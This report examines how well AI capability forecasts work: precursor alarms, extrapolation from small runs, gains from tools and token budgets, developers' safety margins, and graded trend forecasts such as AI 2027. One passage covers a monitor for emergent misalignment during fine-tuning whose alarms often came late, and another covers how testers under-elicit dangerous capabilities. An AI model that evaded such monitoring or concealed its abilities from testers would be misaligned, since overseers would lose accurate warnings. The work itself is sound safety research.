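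A rule based on training loss ranked the original 30 runs equally well, at 0.977, but its median lead was only 50 steps, even though Howe chose the loss threshold that worked best in hindsight. Loss drops sharply when a model starts to copy, so the runs that learned induction first also showed the drop first, and the rule was detecting the event as it happened. Even this worked only because copying was so common in this language that learning it lowered the average loss.

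### A language built to fool the alarm

The first controls were easy to pass. In the original language, the next token depends only on the current one unless something repeats, so a model trained without repetition does not need a previous-token head. The head never formed in those controls, though Howe had expected it to form anyway and cause false alarms.

So Howe designed a "trap" language in which the token before the current one also helps predict the next token. This makes a previous-token head useful even to a model that can't learn induction. The simple rule raised a false alarm on all 10 blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400.

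The repaired alarm sounded only if the model had also begun to get slightly better at copying at the same check, a condition set before the test. With this addition, there were no false alarms on the 10 blocked runs. In 10 ordinary runs, the alarms came in the same order as the events, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The copying signal alone would not have been enough, because it gave premature alarms in 2 of the 10 ordinary runs and had no relation to timing in the first language.

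Small training runs can probably mislead forecasters about dangerous capabilities, because a model will learn molecular biology from textbooks whether or not it ever becomes able to help anyone make a pathogen.

The correctly composed rule raised no false alarms in the 33 blocked runs across all the study's language-model experiments, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9%.

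### From a fixed delay to a proportion

The 975-step gap depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's weights, made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Howe acknowledges that the frozen rule passed its blind tests because neither test happened to change the overall pace of learning.

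Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found something steadier. The alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the way to the event, which gives

event step ≈ 1.19 × alarm step

An alarm at step 5,000 therefore predicts the event at step 5,950, and an alarm at step 10,000 predicts it at step 11,900. Because the rule was derived from existing data, it needed its own blind test. Howe fixed a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step in advance and ran five models at a new learning rate. All five events fell within that range, between 1.16 and 1.23 times the alarm step.

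With only five runs, a range that caught just 80% of events would still pass such a test about a third of the time. The new rule is also less precise. After an alarm at step 5,000, it gives a range of 5,550 to 6,800, about four times as wide as the original rule's window. Nobody has explained why the fraction should be 84%, so there is little reason to assume it holds for other skills.

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, tested the same precursor on public models. Dong fitted one constant on five models from the Pythia family, froze it, and predicted when induction would appear in six others. All six predictions were within 25% of the true time, with a median error of 5%. Five of the six were weaker tests because they were Pythia models trained on a de-duplicated version of the same data. In a separate check, Howe found that five Pythia models all learned induction at about the same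 point, so a single guess for the whole family might have been nearly as accurate. The sixth model, OLMo-1B, is better evidence because it came from another developer and was trained on different data. Dong measured its constant at 1.244, compared with the frozen value of 1.241.

### Predicting a larger model from smaller ones

These warnings come only when a run is well under way. If a training run lasted three months and a skill was going to appear on day 60, a rule like Howe's would trigger a warning around day 50. That leaves time to stop the run, but deciding whether to start it requires a forecast from a different, smaller model.

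Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast skills on which every existing model scores no better than chance. They noticed that fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, makes a skill appear in weaker models, and that more examples make it appear in weaker models still. They modelled the score like this:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

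L is the model's pretraining loss and B is roughly the score from guessing. E is the loss at which the skill starts to appear, and A is how fast the score then rises. E depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E = k × (log D)^α + c

Snell and colleagues fine-tuned saved versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data and fitted all the constants together. They then extrapolated the second formula to the few examples that fit in a prompt, which gave the loss at which a model should begin to show the skill without fine-tuning. They checked these predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

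The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value on all four benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the method could predict the skill from models trained with 4.3 times less compute. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 2.3 for a grammar test and 1.9 for a common-sense test. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the earlier example, a fourfold difference in compute gives a lead of about eight months.

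The 0.1 margin is generous. On the scaling curve that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, a difference of 0.1 in loss at around 10^22 FLOP corresponds to roughly a fivefold difference in compute, which is more than the method's best lead. The comparison is rough because many of the predictions were closer than that and these models follow their own scaling curve. The test was also a backtest, since the larger models already existed, and the researchers compared candidate formulas on the same four benchmarks. Their one open forecast was that Meta's LLaMA 2 family would start solving problems from APPS, a hard coding benchmark, at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion, so the forecast remains untested.

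Later work has made small runs more useful for predicting loss than for predicting skills. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) show that tiny models are extremely sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. They couldn't see a reliable scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, but with 256 they found an accurate one using models of 4 to 34 million parameters. When they extrapolated several such laws, each fitted to a separate sample of runs, the predictions diverged widely. They also cite an earlier study by Lourie in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

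Another approach is to predict a training run's final results from its early part. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave a model expert-written solutions and measured how well it predicted each next token, since a model may learn to predict the text of a good solution before it can write one. They used the first 80,000 steps of training a 7-billion-parameter model to predict its scores at 1.4 million steps. Their average error was 2.4 percentage points, against 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. But the method beat both on only five of ten benchmarks, and all ten were fairly easy multiple-choice tests.

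Whether a small model learns a skill can depend on its random seed, which complicates any forecast from a single run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained models with ten seeds at each of five sizes. On a repetition task, some of the smaller models never learned the skill while others of the same size did, but all ten succeeded at 160 million parameters and above. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found the same split between success and failure in addition and multiple-choice questions, even when they used a smooth measure of performance. If three small runs in ten learn a skill, a developer who trains one model has a 70% chance of missing it, and a developer who trains five still has a 17% chance.

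A small model may also fail for reasons that don't apply to a larger one. In Dong's experiments, a 70-million-parameter model learned induction only if repeated passages made up more than about 27% of its training mix. For a 410-million-parameter model, the minimum was about 17%. If repeated passages made up 20% of the mix, the larger model would learn induction but the small one never would, however long it trained.

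### What frontier developers lack

Howe acknowledges that the work is far removed from frontier models. The method needs a known precursor, and most capabilities of concern don't have one. Interpretability researchers had already worked out how induction heads operate, so Howe knew what to watch. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model becomes able to guide a novice through laboratory work.

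A developer might not need to know the mechanism if skills always appeared in the same order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports a fairly consistent order across models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and suggests using it to check whether a model is ahead of or behind schedule. But knowing the order isn't enough to predict when a skill will appear, and the trap language shows that a model can acquire the earlier ability without ever getting the later one.

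Monitoring a signal doesn't guarantee advance warning either. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor for broad misbehaviour that develops when developers fine-tune a model on narrow data. In the 24 runs where both the alarm and the misbehaviour occurred, the alarm came first in 4, at the same step in 16, and afterwards in 4.

Developers also usually train a frontier model only once, so they have no set of 30 runs from which to measure their own version of the 1.19. They also change their methods from one model to the next. In the grokking experiments, Howe's best-calibrated monitor gave a median of 10,400 steps of notice on runs like those it was tuned on, but the median fell to zero when the training procedure changed.

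Of the missing pieces, blocked controls would cost the most to supply. A full control for a biological capability would be a second frontier model, trained at the same scale but without the relevant biology. Howe thinks developers could in principle build blocked runs at any scale, and considers a library of them the most useful thing to copy from the study. There may be a cheaper way to get repeated runs. Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a finished model and continued training from there, 80 times for each mixture of data. This may not work for controls, because a restarted model keeps most of what the original learned, possibly including the knowledge the control is supposed to lack.

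## How do tools and later improvements change what must be predicted?

A forecaster could predict every detail of a training run and still be wrong about what the model can do, because people later connect it to new software, find better ways to prompt it and let it work for longer. It then starts to solve problems it used to fail. So the claim "this model can break into a corporate network" is incomplete without details of which tools the model had, how the testers prompted it, how many attempts it made and how many tokens it could use on each.

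Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes this as an equation. Slightly simplified, it is

score = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

A model's test score depends on its underlying ability θ, the particular version of the test h, the prompting or agent set-up p, the resource budget r, the judge or marking procedure j, and random error ε. Changing p, r or j can change the score even when θ stays the same. Elicitation means searching for the p and r that give the highest score. Testers can't try every prompt and tool, so a score is usually a lower bound on what the model can do.

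The number of attempts matters as much as the tools. If a model succeeds at a break-in 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten tries and a 92% chance in fifty. A 5% success rate would make the model useless to a company for routine work, but an attacker who can retry safely needs only one success.

### How a finished model gains ability

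*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys improvements of this kind. It includes no new experiments and the models it covers are now old, but it compares very different improvements on one scale.

Software tools let a model do things it would otherwise do badly or not at all. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar, among other tools. It then beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions of fact and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Learning the tools added about 0.1% to Toolformer's training compute.

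An agent scaffold is a program around the model that divides a task into steps, stores notes and feeds the result of each action back to the model. One scaffold, LATS, has the model try several next steps, rate them and go back when one fails. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on a set of programming problems, but used about 80 times as much compute per problem.

Fine-tuning can do more than either when the data suit the task. Researchers further trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM on carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical text, and it then beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on a hard mathematics benchmark.

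Longer run time can also improve a system's results, through more reasoning on one attempt or through more attempts. A version of the coding system AlphaCode with 300 million parameters beat one with 9 billion when the smaller version generated a million candidate solutions and the larger one a thousand. The larger version had used about 100 times as much training compute.

### The compute-equivalent gain

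Davidson and colleagues call ratios like these compute-equivalent gains. To calculate one, a researcher measures a model trained with compute C, adds the improvement and measures it again. The researcher then estimates C′, the training compute at which the model would have reached the higher score without the improvement. The gain is

CEG = C′ / C

Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP solves 30% of a set of problems, and 44% when it can run code. Suppose also that models in the same family that can't run code gain 20 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training compute. Without code, the model would need 10^(14/20), or about 5, times as much training compute (5×10^25 FLOP) to gain the same 14 points. The gain from running code, measured in training compute, is therefore about fivefold.

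The measure is misleading when training compute barely affects the score. If the family gained only 2 points per tenfold increase in compute, the same 14 points would give a gain of ten million, mostly because the comparison curve is so flat. Davidson and colleagues got 1.2 million for one benchmark this way, and thought some of their estimates implausibly high. The gain is undefined for many agent tasks, because a model without tools can't browse the web however much compute it was trained with. A gain of 5 on one benchmark is also less useful than five times the training compute, which tends to improve performance on most tasks.

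With those cautions, most of the improvements in the survey had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining two improvements gives less than the product of their separate gains, but they lacked the data to say how much less.

### What a larger token budget reveals

Evaluators in 2026 have mostly varied the run-time budget directly instead of converting it into training compute. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked on *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* with Irregular, which also tests models on cybersecurity. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

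In AISI's tests, success rates rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the token budget. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might score 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of the 4.6 doublings. If stronger safeguards were required at a score of 20%, this model would cross the threshold at about 14 million tokens, but it would score only a quarter of that in a test that stopped at 2 million. The average run at AISI's 50-million limit cost around $10, so an attacker could easily afford the larger budget.

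AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the same effect on time horizons. A time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the most advanced models on cybersecurity tasks, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. Over the past year's models, the frontier trend was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a forecaster who extrapolated from the smaller one would have underestimated both how capable the models were and how fast they were improving.

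A low token cap is reasonable for comparing models, but it is a poor basis for deciding that one is safe. AISI points out that without the 2.5-million-token limit, models succeed at its narrow tasks so often that nobody can calculate a time horizon. The same limit was the baseline when AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the joint tests in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026).

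Extra tokens help much more on some tasks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised token budgets on seven benchmarks. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose by an average of 11.7 percentage points between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit. A model advising a novice in a laboratory usually can't do this. Token budgets may therefore matter less for warnings about biology than for warnings about hacking, though one medical benchmark is weak evidence for that.

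Gains also shrink at very large token budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on budgets of up to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving, but each tenfold increase in tokens eventually helped less, until extending a session scaled no better than starting independent fresh attempts. A straight line extrapolated from small budgets will therefore eventually overestimate performance.

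Run time also accounts for part of the apparent progress in scaffolds. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) extended the time limits on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by up to 32 times. Most of the gap between scaffolds disappeared, which suggests that the better ones had mainly been faster. A forecaster who allows separately for better scaffolds and longer run time may be counting the same gain twice.

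### Safety margins

The developers' early frameworks used a numerical safety margin to allow for later improvement. Google's 2024 *Frontier Safety Framework* set out a plan to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Google said it was confident that a model would pass its early-warning tests before coming within that margin of a threshold. If so, a model that fails the tests is still outside the margin.

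Events can refute this prediction. If a model does not trigger the warning tests, but a successor with four times its effective compute and two more months of fine-tuning crosses the threshold, the margin was too small. If the successor had needed eight times the effective compute, this would not have refuted the prediction. Google also counted "any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding" as part of a model's capabilities, so it could not have excused a failed prediction by pointing to an ordinary agent scaffold.

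The check requires a figure for effective compute, which outsiders can rarely work out. The company can, but it also has to judge whether the successor crossed the threshold.

Along with the sixfold buffer, Anthropic required testers to spend 1% of compute on elicitation and counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, which made some allowance for attackers who retry. When it dropped these specifics in October 2024, it asked instead for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect results. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months of post-training improvements to six, or a fourfold increase in effective compute, because the shorter schedule had led teams to put frequency ahead of quality.

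The same review found that some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. Anthropic believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. An employee, commenting on the critical post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, said more precisely that under-elicitation had been significant but the models were too far from the thresholds for it to matter. That defence is sound if someone has measured the distance, but Anthropic had just conceded that it could not estimate the buffer with confidence.

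Neither Anthropic's nor Google's 2026 framework gives a number for the margin. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months, with a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps a "safety buffer" of unstated size, and Google may move its alert threshold if it judges that a model is still far from the danger level. Google's testers now aim to use suitable scaffolds and run-time compute, so the tests have probably improved, but outsiders can no longer tell whether a margin held. The companies can fairly reply that a precise number nobody can justify is worse than none. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists better measurement as a research priority, partly because it would reduce the need for large margins.

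Another problem with margins stated in months is that the amount of progress in a month changes. At the rate used earlier, effective compute grows ninefold in a year and threefold in six months. At twice that pace, which is roughly what METR found at Anthropic, it grows ninefold in six months, more than the entire old buffer. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* said in 2024 that six months was fine for the time being but would become uncomfortable once progress sped up.

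### Which gains would have fitted

The survey by Davidson and colleagues allows a rough test of a sixfold margin. The gains marked "above" are minimum estimates.

| Improvement | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Within sixfold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | School mathematics | About 5 | Yes |
| AlphaCode's six methods for choosing and improving solutions | Competitive programming | About 6 | Borderline |
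| LATS scaffold | Short programming problems | Above 10 | No |
| Toolformer's tools | Factual questions | Above 20 | No |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | School mathematics | Above 26 | No |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | Competition mathematics | Above 67 | No |

The gain from the same fine-tuning is within the margin on one mathematics test and far outside it on another, so a margin that holds for one dangerous skill may fail for a different one. The table probably makes margins look worse than they were, because researchers tend to publish on the benchmarks where their methods work best, and because both companies accounted for post-training gains separately, in months. A gain of 20 would have made Google's prediction wrong only if it arrived within three months of the test. But if a developer has released a model's weights, users can keep improving it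 long after the three months the prediction covers.

The gain from longer runs can also be measured in months of progress. AISI had estimated that time horizons on its cybersecurity tasks doubled every 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon from 2 hours to 14 hours, which is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at that rate. This gain needed no new model or technique, and it would have exceeded a margin of three or six months. A developer that had tested at 50 million tokens would already have the gain in its results, so thorough elicitation reduces the margin a developer needs.

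### Testing future tools on present models

If an access-conditional prediction names tools that already exist, researchers can give those tools to current models now. Testing older models in the same way helps separate the effect of the tools from the effect of better models. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* did this for token budgets, using a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. At 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. So on this test, eighteen months of better models improved results far more than a tenfold increase in the token budget.

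Researchers can sometimes imitate a tool that doesn't exist yet. McFadyen and colleagues told models after each answer whether it was correct, as a perfect automatic checker would. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, the feedback made no statistically significant difference. This test could have shown, before anyone built a reliable checker, that a prediction of large gains on all three was wrong about two of them. Researchers could imitate a robot laboratory by having a technician carry out the model's instructions word for word on a harmless procedure.

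A positive result from such a test is conclusive, because it shows that a current model already has the capability. A negative result is weaker evidence, because better models often get more out of the same tools. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools, and the newer models AISI tested gained the most from extra tokens. A negative result is stronger evidence if researchers test several generations of models and find that the tool's benefit is not growing.

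An access-conditional prediction has to state the tools, the token budget, the number of attempts and whether the model learns when it has succeeded. The budget is the easiest of these to anticipate. As token prices fall, ordinary users will be able to afford runs that only well-funded laboratories can afford today, so an expensive test now directly shows what those users will later be able to do with the same model.

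## How have extrapolations of capability trends compared with later results?

Many forecasters plot test results against release dates, draw a line through the points and extend it to the level that worries them, without trying to explain how the capability arises. Some of the dates they predicted this way have now passed.

### Measuring models in human hours

Ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to tracking long-term trends, because models soon score close to the maximum and the harder test that follows has a different scale. METR avoided this problem by ranking tasks by how long they take people. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from single steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds to research problems that can take an expert eight hours. METR could therefore place GPT-2,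 which could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same scale as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs.

For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task. In simple form it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^k)

T is the time a skilled person needs for a task, and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of T at which the model completes half of tasks. If k is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon completes one-hour tasks 80% of the time and sixteen-hour tasks 20% of the time. The horizon describes how difficult the work is, and the model may finish it in minutes.

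If the horizon doubles every d months, the wait until it reaches a threshold H is

months = d × log2(H / h)

A threshold at eight times today's value is three doublings away, which would take 12 months at a four-month doubling time and 21 months at a seven-month one. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It also predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, so this forecast cannot be fully checked for another year.

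Estimates of the doubling time are much more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would move the date of reaching a threshold stated in hours by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one.

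The same proportional increase in time horizon can also require different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A forecaster who fitted a line while models were improving from 3 to 30 minutes would have predicted too much progress beyond 30 minutes. The recent doublings are well above 30 minutes, so each probably represents more improvement than the early ones did.

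Choosing H is a larger difficulty. Even for software engineering, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows which horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. If one forecaster sets H at a month of human work and another at a year, their thresholds are 3.6 doublings apart. Their predicted dates then differ by 14 months at the fast rate and 25 at the slow one, even if they agree on every data point.

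In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam doubts that METR's hours reflect the length of real tasks AI can handle, and compares the trend with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than METR's trend implied. A program can check the answers to METR's tasks, but it often can't check office work. This gap matters less for forecasting cyberattacks, where an exploit either works or fails, than for forecasting a novice's laboratory work.

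### Benchmark scores for January 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods for predicting the benchmark scores of the best models. Some methods predicted scores directly from release date or training compute. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, then used an S-shaped curve to convert it into a score. These measures included a summary of each model's results on other benchmarks and its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers.

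The backtest sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the next one. Release date combined with the benchmark summary did best, with a typical error (root mean square) of 8.2 percentage points. The error was 9.5 points for release date combined with Elo, 11.9 for compute alone and 12.5 for release date alone. The real forecasts used the Elo version because almost every leading model has a public rating.

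The backtest was easier than the real forecasts because it used question-and-answer tests and some of its windows covered only two months, while the forecasts were for agents doing multi-step work almost a year ahead. Even so, one forecast was fairly accurate. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 87% by January 2026 on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real bugs from software projects, and the best score at the end of 2025 was 81%. The 6-point error is smaller than the method's typical error in the backtest. Assuming no progress from the 62% that the best public scaffold had reached with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have given an error of 19 points.

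The forecasters had expected their forecast to be too low. Their data came mostly from models that improved through pretraining, and they warned that reasoning models might make progress faster than forecast. Reasoning models spread during 2025, but the score still fell short of the forecast.

The other forecast for the same benchmark was 54%, for agents in a plain scaffold limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The gap between 54% and 87% is more than five times the eventual error, so the choice of scaffold mattered much more than the choice of trend line. Grading the lower figure would require running the January 2026 models in the same scaffold. The forecasts for Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, were 55% and 66%, and the higher one can't be graded cleanly because it doesn't specify the scaffold or the number of attempts.

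Forecasts for RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, show how imprecisely a short trend predicts when AI will reach a threshold. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 0.73 for January 2026, where 1 is the level of human experts, and estimated that AI would reach 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval that wide is reasonable for a trend fitted to eight models, but almost any outcome this decade would fall within it.

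### How *AI 2027* fared

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI automates its own development during 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when writing began. The story included figures that could turn out wrong.

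*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared those figures with what happened. The table shows some of its results, along with the benchmark forecast by Pimpale and colleagues.

| Forecast | Predicted | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues: SWE-Bench Verified, January 2026 | 87% | 81% at the end of 2025 | 6 points too high |
| *AI 2027*: SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | 10.5 points too high |
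| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's yearly revenue rate in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | About 10% too low |
| *AI 2027*: a company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | About 4 months too early |
| *AI 2027*: coding time horizon, as first graphed | Full pace | 66% of that pace | About 50% too fast |
| *AI 2027*: all the numerical predictions together | Full pace | About 65% of that pace | About 50% too fast |

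The *AI 2027* forecast for SWE-Bench was less accurate than it looks. The best score was already 72% when the forecast began, so *AI 2027* predicted a gain of 13 points, but the actual gain was 2.5 points.

The 65% overall figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories before combining them because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The story's takeoff ends 32 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would take 49 months and end in spring 2029, while at 84% it would take 38 months and end in summer 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo added in an update that newer data had moved their preferred figure to about 75% by July 2026.

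The time-horizon result needs similar care because the graph in the original story contained an error. Progress was at 104% of the pace predicted by a central trajectory from the model behind the story. The authors disclosed both this figure and the one measured against the graph. But readers in April 2025 could see only the graph, so it is fairer to grade that.

They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace, though such predictions leave a grader more room for generosity. The story described a leading 2025 model that could give substantial help to terrorists designing biological weapons. They counted this as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had moved their models to a higher biology safeguard level. Those moves were precautionary judgements by the companies and don't measure what a terrorist could do. Another extrapolation, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, predicted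 human-level general AI by 2027. An outside assessment, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), marks three of its main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade.

The AI Futures team had already moved its dates later during 2025. In December it published a new model, and Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" became late 2029. That milestone is the point at which a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *AI 2027* had put a similar milestone in March 2027. By April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier, to mid-2028, and the group had cut its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

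### A change of pace at Anthropic

The largest revision followed METR's investigation at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

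Their main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Kaplan published for Claude models in December. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and fitting a line to every developer's models gave 1.4. Estimates of acceleration generally depend on such choices. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* prepares its data in four ways, for example counting only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, to check whether a finding depends on the preparation.

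Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further weaknesses that METR pointed out. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate also rests partly on models that Anthropic had not released. An estimate that excluded the newest ones was 1.7.

Most researchers who guessed beforehand guessed lower. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. If the 1.9 figure is right and mostly due to AI, Greenblatt's range captured less than half of the extra speed, but if the truth is near METR's lower figure of 1.3, he was about right.

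Outsiders cannot settle the matter from the published report either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". In a response reproduced by AP, Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. That is a serious reason, because a faster race would increase the risk that METR was measuring.

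The redactions make some conclusions harder to check than others. Anthropic has since published index scores for many of its models, so outsiders can re-estimate part of the 1.9 figure. There is much less public support for METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration, or for its failure to find any bottleneck that would stop progress within a year. On those points, Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Because readers can't check the 80% estimate, it is a poor standard for judging other people's forecasts.

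In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures team inferred from METR's figures that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. They published the update five days after the report, on the same day that Anthropic declared its own research threshold met. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of this happening by November 2026. If the 1.7 figure is right, a 4% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible.

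They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. This is the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. It is a harder milestone than the automated coder, which Kokotajlo had placed in late 2029 eleven months earlier, so the forecast has moved earlier by at least two years.

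The team's dates have moved by two years in each direction within two years, so they are uncertain by at least that much, even if the stated interval is narrower. Revising a forecast on strong evidence is still good practice, and the team published its old probabilities so that others could see the miss. The new estimates include several simple extrapolations that give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Nearly all of them depend on Anthropic's index, its staff's reports of their own productivity or its figures on automated research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, largely agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

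### Why a good fit can miss the turn

Pimpale and colleagues found that straight lines accounted for more than 91% of the variation in their general measures of ability. But a close fit is weak evidence about whether the pace has just changed.

Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months for six and a half years, then every three and a half months for the next six months. A single line fitted to all seven years on a log scale gives a doubling time of 6.9 months and still accounts for over 99% of the variation, because the last six months are such a small part of the record. That fit puts a threshold three doublings away about 21 months off, but at the new pace it would be reached in ten and a half months.

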